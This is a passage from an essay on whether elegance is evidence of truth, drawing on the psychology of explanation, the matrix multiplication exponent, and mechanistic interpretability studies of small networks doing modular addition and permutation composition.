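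The explanation for the bias towards simple functions may count against simple mechanisms. Simple functions are common because very many weight settings produce them. If training lands on a fairly typical one of these settings, there is no particular reason to expect it to be one of the few whose mechanism a person would find tidy. This is only a plausibility argument, because nobody has counted the tidy settings and training may not land on a typical one.

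Many training methods also penalise large weights, but this does not always remove unnecessary parts. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the same signal is available from 100 neurons. Taking all of it from one neuron requires a weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1. Taking a hundredth from each requires 100 weights of 0.01, which give a total penalty of 0.01. In this case the penalty favours spreading the job across many neurons. Other penalties, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, would not have this effect, so the answer again depends on how the network was trained.

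The evidence therefore only partly meets Sober's condition. It gives researchers some reason to try simple functions first when guessing what function a network has learned, at least for common designs and regular data. But it doesn't justify preferring the simpler of two mechanisms that compute the same function.

### Why people might overrate simple explanations

People would probably prefer simple explanations even if simplicity were no guide to truth. Tania Lombrozo tested this with four experiments in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007). Participants acted as doctors to aliens. A patient had two symptoms, and either one disease had caused both or a different disease had caused each. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, and in some experiments told participants how common each disease was.

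Suppose, for example, that among 750 aliens, 5 have the disease that causes both symptoms and 150 have each of the other two diseases. If the diseases are independent, about 30 aliens (150 × 150/750) will have both of the other two. The patient's symptoms are then six times as likely to come from those two diseases as from the single one.

Lombrozo found that participants wanted disproportionate evidence before they would give up the single disease, and often kept it when a more complicated explanation was somewhat more probable. People who chose the simple explanation when it was improbable also tended to overestimate how common its disease had been. This second result is more worrying because it suggests that preferring an explanation can distort someone's view of the evidence. In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Elizabeth Bonawitz and Lombrozo found a similar demand for extra evidence in preschool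 children who were explaining what had set off a toy.

The preference for simplicity has limits. In Lombrozo's last experiment, participants accepted the complicated explanation when the probability information supported it unambiguously. *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2017) found that people preferred explanations from the internet that mentioned more causes. Neither finding is directly about scientists. But an interpretability researcher comparing two accounts of a circuit usually has ambiguous evidence, which is when Lombrozo's participants relied on simplicity.

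A strong feeling that a neat explanation must be correct is therefore weak evidence, since people would probably have the feeling whether or not the explanation was correct. This doesn't show that simple explanations are usually false, because people can have a poor reason for a correct belief.

Selective memory can also make elegance seem more reliable than it is. Suppose scientists propose 100 elegant theories and 100 inelegant ones, and 10 of each succeed, so elegance makes no difference. If textbooks describe all 10 elegant successes but only 2 of the inelegant ones, and leave out the failures, a student will learn that five out of six successful theories were elegant. To find out whether elegance helps, researchers have to count the failures and all the inelegant successes too.

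McAllister mentions two failures of simplicity that its advocates rarely discuss. John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory, assumed that elements combine in the simplest numerical proportions, and wrongly concluded that water contains one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. Ernst Mach, who thought that science should describe the facts with the least possible effort, was one of the last notable physicists to doubt that atoms exist. Aesthetic induction distorts the record further. If successful theories come to look beautiful because they succeeded, people looking back will find most true theories beautiful, even if nobody could have identified them by their beauty at the time.

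### The matrix multiplication exponent

A forecast recorded before the answer is known avoids this problem. Computer scientists made one about how many steps it takes to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that such methods can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Robinson reported in 2005 that most researchers believed it was 2.

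In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. In October it had published a method that reaches this exponent, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave a more elementary construction. The November paper proves that no method can do better. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million to produce a million entries. The proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm could be used to shrink certain networks, which check whether all the words in a list are different, below the minimum size proved in companion papers.

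Researchers had several reasons to expect ω to be 2, most of them unrelated to beauty. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) attributes the conjecture to the lack of any proven lower bound above 2. The best known exponent had also fallen from 3 to about 2.37. In the 2000s, Henry Cohn, Chris Umans and others developed an approach based on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and made two conjectures, either of which would have implied that ω is 2. *Which groups are amenable to proving exponent two for matrix multiplication?* (Blasiak, Church and colleagues, 2017) still described the approach as potentially strong enough to prove this, although a recent result had ruled out one class of groups.

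Umans also gave aesthetic reasons. He told Robinson that many things about the group-theoretic method had "worked out in a beautiful way", which made it seem like the right approach. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), he said, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," but added that scientific thinking is hard to distinguish from wishful thinking. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who several times held the record for the fastest method, recalled that when she asked Strassen whether 2 was possible, he said "no" five times.

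The lack of a lower bound above 2 was weaker evidence for ω = 2 than it looked, because such bounds are extremely hard to prove. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science. Researchers would therefore probably have had no such bound whether ω was 2 or 9/4, so by the Bayesian argument its absence hardly favoured either value. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in 2, and had been sceptical because he knew of no strong argument either way.

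The exponent's true value is fairly elegant too. Aaronson was surprised that it is rational at all, and Maier explains that it comes from a geometric picture of a tripod with three equal arms. Someone who had expected only that the exponent would be a neat number would have been right, but couldn't have worked out which neat number from that alone.

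## How small networks learn modular addition

The best-known neat explanation in mechanistic interpretability concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The task is so small that researchers can test a network on every pair of numbers, and a well-trained network gets essentially all of them right. Researchers therefore don't dispute the networks' answers, but they still disagree about how the networks compute them.

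### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly learned those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

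The network seemed to treat numbers as angles, a method that later researchers named the Clock. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The embedding places each input on a circle, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa) for the first number and (cos wb, sin wb) for the second. The attention and MLP layers then find the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

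sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. The network needs no separate step for starting again after p, because an angle of 390° is the same as one of 30°.

One frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With modulus p = 113 and frequency k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

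The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the loss (the penalty that training minimises) fell to about a fifth of its original value. The remaining 5% of the variance was therefore not helping the network answer correctly. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly harmed the network's performance, while removing all the other frequencies did not.

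The explanation also accounted for why the network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved suddenly, after thousands of passes through the data. This is a large part of why the explanation became a model of what interpretability could achieve. Nanda and colleagues tracked during training how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do without them. The circular mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

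Nanda and colleagues said their work showed that "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it as a case study and calls the algorithm clever. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the Fourier transforms behind the algorithm, which break a pattern into waves, "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task", and generalises the algorithm to other groups, such as permutations. Researchers have since proposed that language models use the Clock too.

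The evidence was stronger for some steps than for others. The circles were visible in the embedding, and the output fitted the formula. Nanda and colleagues also found cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) in the MLP's activations, but they did not work out how the MLP produced them. A person would use the trigonometric identities to get from the circles to the output. The claim that the network multiplied the same quantities was partly an inference from how well the circles and the output formula fitted together.

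### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with normal attention seemed to use the Clock algorithm.

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Normal attention can do this because it multiplies the information from each position by a weight that depends on the input. A network with fixed attention has to rely on its MLP, whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Two such neurons can easily compute an absolute value, but multiplying two inputs is harder.

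According to Zhong and colleagues, the network with fixed attention averages the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can determine the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The algorithm is called Pizza because these lines divide the disc into slices.

On a 12-hour clock, with k = 1 and angles measured clockwise from the top, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points, which is near the centre in the direction of 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. On this clock, 6 and 7 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is in the direction of 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side, and doubling 195° gives 390°, or 30° again. A network can approximate the doubling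 with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

The two algorithms give answer c these scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 3 it is |cos 105°|, or 0.26. The Clock gives the right answer, 1, a score of 1 and the next number, 2, a score of 0.87. The Pizza algorithm multiplies both scores by the factor, which reduces them to 0.26 and 0.22. For 6 and 7 the factor is 0.97, so the same answer leads by a much larger margin. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other on the dial, the factor is 0 and every answer gets the same score. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

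Both algorithms pick the right answer, so Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by their logits. They kept only one circle of the embedding at a time and compared the resulting logits with each algorithm's formula. In the network with fixed attention, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in those logits and the Pizza formula about 99%.

The second test, gradient symmetry, compares the effect on a logit of a small change in the first number's embedding with the effect of the same change in the second's. If the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm, the effects are the same. In the Clock algorithm they generally differ, because the effect of changing one number's coordinates depends on the other's. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with normal attention. This result partly reflects the design, because fixed attention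 adds the two embeddings before the MLP receives them, apart from one route that carries the second number's embedding separately. The network therefore has little chance to treat them differently.

The third test was whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A ratio near 0 means that a − b accounts for nearly all the variation. They got 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with normal attention. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how much the logits vary overall.

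Together, the tests are good evidence that the network with fixed attention does not use the Clock. Its circular embedding would have suggested the Clock to anyone who already knew that neat algorithm. Researchers who favored the Clock were right about the circles and the frequencies, but the circles do not determine which algorithm the network uses.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention they kept. Networks with more of it tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and networks with less tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention to switch from Pizza to Clock. After several tries, the researchers got a very wide network to learn Pizza even with fully normal attention.

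Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of their successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. They left these for later study, and researchers have paid far more attention to the neat cases than to the rest. The criterion for a circle was strict, so the figures probably exclude some networks that were nearly circular. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

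### Opening the MLP

Even the Pizza explanation had left out how the MLP doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had mostly established that it does so by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, showed that it approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

with φ running over a full circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas. In the network they studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles was within 3% to 5% of the integral.

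Yip and colleagues then used the integral in a compact proof, which uses an explanation of a network to guarantee something about it with less computation than trying every input. The proof guaranteed only that the error was below a bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the loose bound to not fully understanding why the rectangles fit the curve so well. Compact proofs are a useful check on elegance, because a beautiful formula that left out important details could not support a tight guarantee.

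They also noticed something that neither neat formula would have led them to expect. When they compared the formulas with the complete logits of this supposed Pizza network, the Clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The cause was a small second wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c),

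which helps the right answer most when the two inputs are nearly opposite, exactly where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. In the 12-hour example, suppose that this term has two-fifths of the weight of the main one. The right answer then scores 0.61 for 10 and 3, and 0.62 for 6 and 7, instead of 0.26 and 0.97. The result looks very much like the Clock, which gives both pairs the same score.

Zhong and colleagues got 99% for the Pizza formula after reducing the embedding to one circle, which also removes the second wave, so their figure describes the main mechanism accurately but not the intact network. Part of the original case for the Clock is also weaker, because a network that averages its inputs can produce logits that fit the Clock formula with an R² of 0.98. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is therefore not good evidence that their network multiplied its inputs. In Ayonrinde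 and Jaburi's terms, the Clock formula can be faithful to a network's behaviour without being faithful to its steps.

### One template for both algorithms

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their design or starting weights. If it is false, explaining one network may reveal little about another. The two algorithms were apparently a counterexample, which Zhong and colleagues had found in one of the simplest tasks anyone had studied.

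McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us work with several small remainders instead of one large number. For example, to add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can add their remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. Modulo 3, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. Modulo 4, it is 2 + 3 = 5, which reduces to 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4 is 1, so the answer is 1.

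This can't work directly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors except 1. But each frequency still puts the numbers in a different order round its circle. One circle in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network has frequency 17. Each number's neighbours on that circle are the numbers 7 more and 7 less, because 7 × 17 is one more than twice 59. A neuron tuned to this circle might respond to a run such as 3, 10, 17 and 24. A coset is a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, and McCracken and colleagues call a run like this an approximate coset. Other frequencies pick out different runs, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

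McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Networks trained to add modulo 66 did favour frequencies that give exact cosets, but they also used others, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. The researchers then loosened the theorem to cover both. Their elegant guess was wrong as it stood, but it led them to a more general explanation.

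Their version makes a prediction that could have failed. The number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. They prove that m randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 59,000. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, and plain MLPs, on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with n. One exception is a single-hidden-layer MLP with no trainable embedding, which uses about n/2 frequencies for reasons they don't know.

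The unifying template requires only several frequencies and neurons that respond to runs of numbers, so it doesn't specify whether a network multiplies its inputs or averages them. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement in different ways. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that the Clock and the Pizza could both fit the template and still be different mechanisms. The template's name also makes the process sound tidier than it is, because it suggests that a network finds the one number that belongs to every run. The network actually adds up scores, and the right answer has the highest total by a margin.

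### A disc in both networks

Several of the same researchers made a stronger claim in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that networks labelled Clock and Pizza represent their inputs in the same way, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it "does not occur naturally in practice".

Part of their argument is a theorem about the first MLP layer. It assumes that each neuron with a given frequency receives an input of the form

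cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. The shifts must vary over a continuous range and follow the same distribution for both numbers, which is plausible because a + b equals b + a. There must also be at least two such neurons. Two outcomes are then possible. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the whole group carries only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These give the midpoint of the Pizza algorithm (doubled), and the midpoints of all the pairs fill a disc. If the shifts differ, the group carries cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which it takes two angles to fix a point.

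The Clock needs cos w(a + b), which appears in neither case. But its absence follows almost immediately from the form assumed for the neurons, which has no product of a coordinate of a and a coordinate of b. The theorem is therefore only as strong an objection to the Clock as the evidence that real neurons have this form.

That evidence is fairly good. McCracken and colleagues had found that the form fits the great majority of first-layer neurons, including those in networks with normal attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also took the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the neurons belonging to one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues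 had treated as characteristic of a Pizza network.

They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly show whether its two shifts are equal. The shifts were mostly equal or nearly so in networks with normal attention and in those with fixed attention, and the distributions for these two designs were nearly the same. A plain MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced the torus. Individual neurons in such a network treat the two numbers differently, which supports McAllister's point about symmetrical phenomena.

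Results in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' appendices complicate the conclusion. On a scale where 0 means that two distributions are identical, the networks with normal and fixed attention differed by only about 0.03 in where their neurons responded most strongly. They differed by 0.78 on gradient symmetry, which the researchers label a very strong difference in their table. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention contain a wave that depends on a + b, in addition to the assumed form. The Clock requires this kind of term, and the researchers take it to show that attention acts as a weak multiplier. Their experiments also used only the modulus 59, so they did not re-examine the network from which Nanda and colleagues had derived the Clock.

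Networks labelled Clock probably begin mainly with the Pizza's midpoint, with attention adding a smaller contribution of the kind the Clock describes. It is less certain that no ordinary training run produces a Clock. The conclusion about universality also depends on how broadly one defines a shared solution. Adding the two numbers' coordinates together reduces the torus to a disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as one family. To predict how a particular network would respond to damage, a researcher would still need to know which of the two shapes it had.

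### Work since the disc result

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of how neurons combine in a two-layer network without attention. Each neuron has one frequency and adds a noisy contribution to the scores of several answers. With enough neurons, most but not all of the noise cancels. In an idealised version that squares each neuron's input, the network favours a + b but also gives smaller boosts to 2a and 2b. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, for example, the correct answer, 13, scores 10.5, while 20 and 6 score 4.75 each and every other number scores −1. The Clock and Pizza formulas, taken one frequency at a time, do not make these false peaks obvious.

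After training, He and colleagues also replaced the function that the neurons apply. Accuracy stayed at 100% with absolute values and squares, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with functions that treat positive and negative inputs as opposites, such as the cube. These results fit the Pizza account, in which the absolute value is the essential step. They are weak evidence about whether the Clock ever occurs, because the network is designed to add the two embeddings.

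*The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, still accepts the original account, describing the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. Its own result supports continuing to look for neat explanations. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, and earlier work had suggested that their method was less interpretable than the one for addition. They looked that way because the analysis used waves suited to addition. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. The untidy first appearance would have misled a researcher who relied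 on it, just as the Pizza network's tidy circles would have led one to mistake it for a Clock.

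## Three explanations of networks that compose permutations

Researchers have trained small networks to predict the result of shuffling a row of objects twice. Unlike modular addition, where a + b equals b + a, the result depends on the order of the shuffles. Three teams explained this kind of network in different ways. The first proposed an elegant algebraic explanation, in which the network multiplies matrices. The second could not find this multiplication and proposed that the network sorts shuffles by where they send particular objects. The third found structure that both had overlooked, and used a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete enough to prove that a network gives the right answers.

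### Shuffles, cosets and matrices

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. Three objects have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place. Doing one permutation after another gives a permutation, but the order can matter. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. Mathematicians write xy for doing y first and then x. They call the set of all permutations of the objects a group, because any two members combine to make a member and each member has one that undoes it.

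Four objects have 24 permutations, and six leave the fourth object where it is. Combining any two of these six gives one of the six, so they form a subgroup. The other 18 split into three sets of six, according to whether they move the fourth object to the first, second or third place. These three sets and the subgroup itself are the subgroup's cosets. Sorting the 24 permutations by which object they bring to the fourth place gives a second kind of coset.

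A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2-by-2 matrix can describe. The simpler sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

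Representations that can't be broken down into smaller ones are called irreducible. The 120 permutations of five objects have seven of these, with matrices ranging from 1-by-1 to 6-by-6. The most important here is the standard representation. Its 4-by-4 matrices move five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, just as the 2-by-2 matrices move the corners of the triangle.

The networks receive two permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that combines them. The inputs are arbitrary labels, so they don't indicate that a permutation rearranges objects. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and a typical network has a single layer of 128 neurons.

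### Multiplying matrices

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed the matrix explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. On their account, the network first converts x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of some representation ρ. It then multiplies them to get ρ(xy). Finally, it gives each possible answer z the score

tr ρ(xyz⁻¹),

where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, xyz⁻¹ leaves everything in place and the trace is as large as possible. With the triangle's matrices, the right answer scores 2, three of the wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

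In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces from two representations, the sign and the standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. They could also recover the standard matrix for xy almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Removing that component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

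The explanation's weak point was the multiplication. The neurons add their inputs and replace negative totals with zero, and the researchers worked out explicitly how such neurons could multiply 1-by-1 matrices, but not how they could multiply larger ones. Among the neurons that used the standard representation, the matrix for xy accounted for only 11.3% of the variance. The separate matrices for x and y accounted for most of the rest, but 12.1% fitted none of the three. The researchers suggested that this remainder was a side effect of multiplying with such simple neurons.

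### Sorting by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and looked at each neuron's input before the step that removes negative values. They found that each permutation's contribution took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. This was true, at least approximately, of more than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks.

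One of their examples is a neuron that detects whether two permutations together move an object from place 5 to place 1. The permutation y acts first. It moves the object from place 5 to some place k, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as k runs from 1 to 5. The permutation x then moves whatever is in some place m to place 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as m runs from 1 to 5. The total is 2(k − m), which is zero exactly when k equals m, so that x moves the object from where y left it to place 1.

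A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where the total is negative. One of the two neurons is therefore active whenever the object does not end up in place 1, and the output layer then favours the answers that send it elsewhere. The results for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identify the answer, and no step in the process multiplies matrices.

Stander and colleagues argued that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both xy and the candidate answer z. For cosets like those in the example, this count is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place. The trace of the standard matrix for xyz⁻¹ is always one less than this count. The right answer shares five cosets with xy and has a trace of 4, while an answer that is wrong by a single swap shares three and has a trace of 2. So a close fit between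 the logits and the traces can't show which explanation is right.

The matrices recovered from the neurons can't show which explanation is right either. The 25 facts about which object goes where, written as ones and zeros, fill a 5-by-5 matrix, and a change of coordinates turns this into the standard matrix for xy. Researchers who look for that matrix will therefore find it even in a network that sorts by cosets. The two explanations differ in how the network computes this information, since one requires it to multiply matrix entries and the other requires only sums that cancel.

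The distinct values favour the coset explanation, because the matrix explanation doesn't predict them. But the coset explanation was incomplete too. Many sets of values cancel in the right cases, but some also nearly cancel in the wrong ones, which would make the network unreliable. The coset explanation also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

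### A small set of vectors

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that accounts for both sets of observations. If we draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of the triangle to its corners, the representation's matrices only move these arrows onto one another, although they could rotate an arbitrary arrow to a new direction. In networks trained on four objects, the weights contained four such vectors, pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, the standard representation has five such vectors in four dimensions.

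Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set, b and b′, and all the neurons share a fixed direction a. The score for answer z is a sum over all pairs:

S(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] × max(0, b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′).

Because the matrices only rearrange the set, we can relabel its members. Let c be the vector that ρ(x) moves to b, and let c′ be the vector that b′ becomes under ρ(y). The formula is then

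S(z) = −Σ [c · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′] × max(0, a · (c − c′)).

For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so the first factor is c · c′. This is largest when c and c′ are the same vector. The minus sign would make that pair's penalty the largest, but the second factor is zero when the vectors are the same, so this penalty doesn't apply to the right answer. For a wrong answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves c′ onto some other vector, and some of the penalties apply.

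Suppose the triangle's three vectors have components of 1, 0 and −1 along a. Then the right answer scores 2, two of the wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. These scores are the same for all permutations x and y, because the formula depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that each neuron uses one representation. Stander and colleagues were right about cosets, because the permutations that move b to a particular vector form a coset. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in their example would be the components of the five vectors along a. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties comes from a set of vectors like this. They also explain how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier explanation did. There is one neuron for each pair (or several that add up to one), all the neurons use the same a, and their output weights match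 the inputs.

The vector-set explanation takes longer to state than "the network multiplies matrices", and many people would find it less elegant. But a researcher can use the extra detail to calculate what the neurons do, while the shorter explanation gives only the result.

### Why some representations are more common

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often. This was only roughly true across 50 networks. The networks learned the standard representation much more often than its "sign-standard" variant, even though the two have matrices of the same size and differ only in that the variant multiplies those for odd permutations by −1.

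A possible explanation is that the sign-standard representation needs more neurons. The extra minus signs turn some vectors into their opposites, so its smallest set contains ten vectors instead of five. With one neuron for each pair, a complete circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons instead of 5² = 25, which is a large difference in a network with 128. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. The match is loose, since the earlier team described three of the representations as about equally common. One of those three would need 144 neurons for a complete circuit, more than the network has, so some networks had probably learned only part of one.

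Later work on training supports only part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised version of training on every pair, with neurons that square their inputs. They proved that each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single irreducible representation, and that its weights reduce to pairs of vectors instead of full matrices. Wu and colleagues had found both by inspection. But He and colleagues also found that representations with larger matrices were more common in very wide networks, because random starting weights give them an early advantage. The number of neurons needed may therefore matter only when neurons are scarce.

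*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proved that some two-layer networks learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the researcher encodes the inputs. But nobody can yet predict in general which representations a network will use. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) includes this among the things that researchers still discover only after training.

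### Proving that a network works

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, the kind of guarantee that Yip and colleagues had derived for modular addition. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the method on networks that pick the largest of several numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend it as a way to judge accuracy and simplicity together.

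1. The researchers label each neuron with its representation and its vectors.
2. A program checks that the labels are consistent and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
3. The program calculates the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one. Since the scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, one pair of inputs is enough.
4. For each pair of inputs, the program calculates a limit on how much of this margin the real network's differences from the idealised one could remove.
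5. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must get that pair right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof guarantees nothing, though the network may still be right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network will differ too much from the real one.

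Trying every input takes time proportional to the cube of the number of permutations, while the proof takes time proportional to the square. On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The proof time excludes the time spent finding the labels. Wu and colleagues searched for labels several times for each network and kept those that gave the best guarantee.

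All 100 networks were essentially perfect, but the coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every one. Its proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation does not specify, and the resulting limits were far larger than the margins. The vector-set explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

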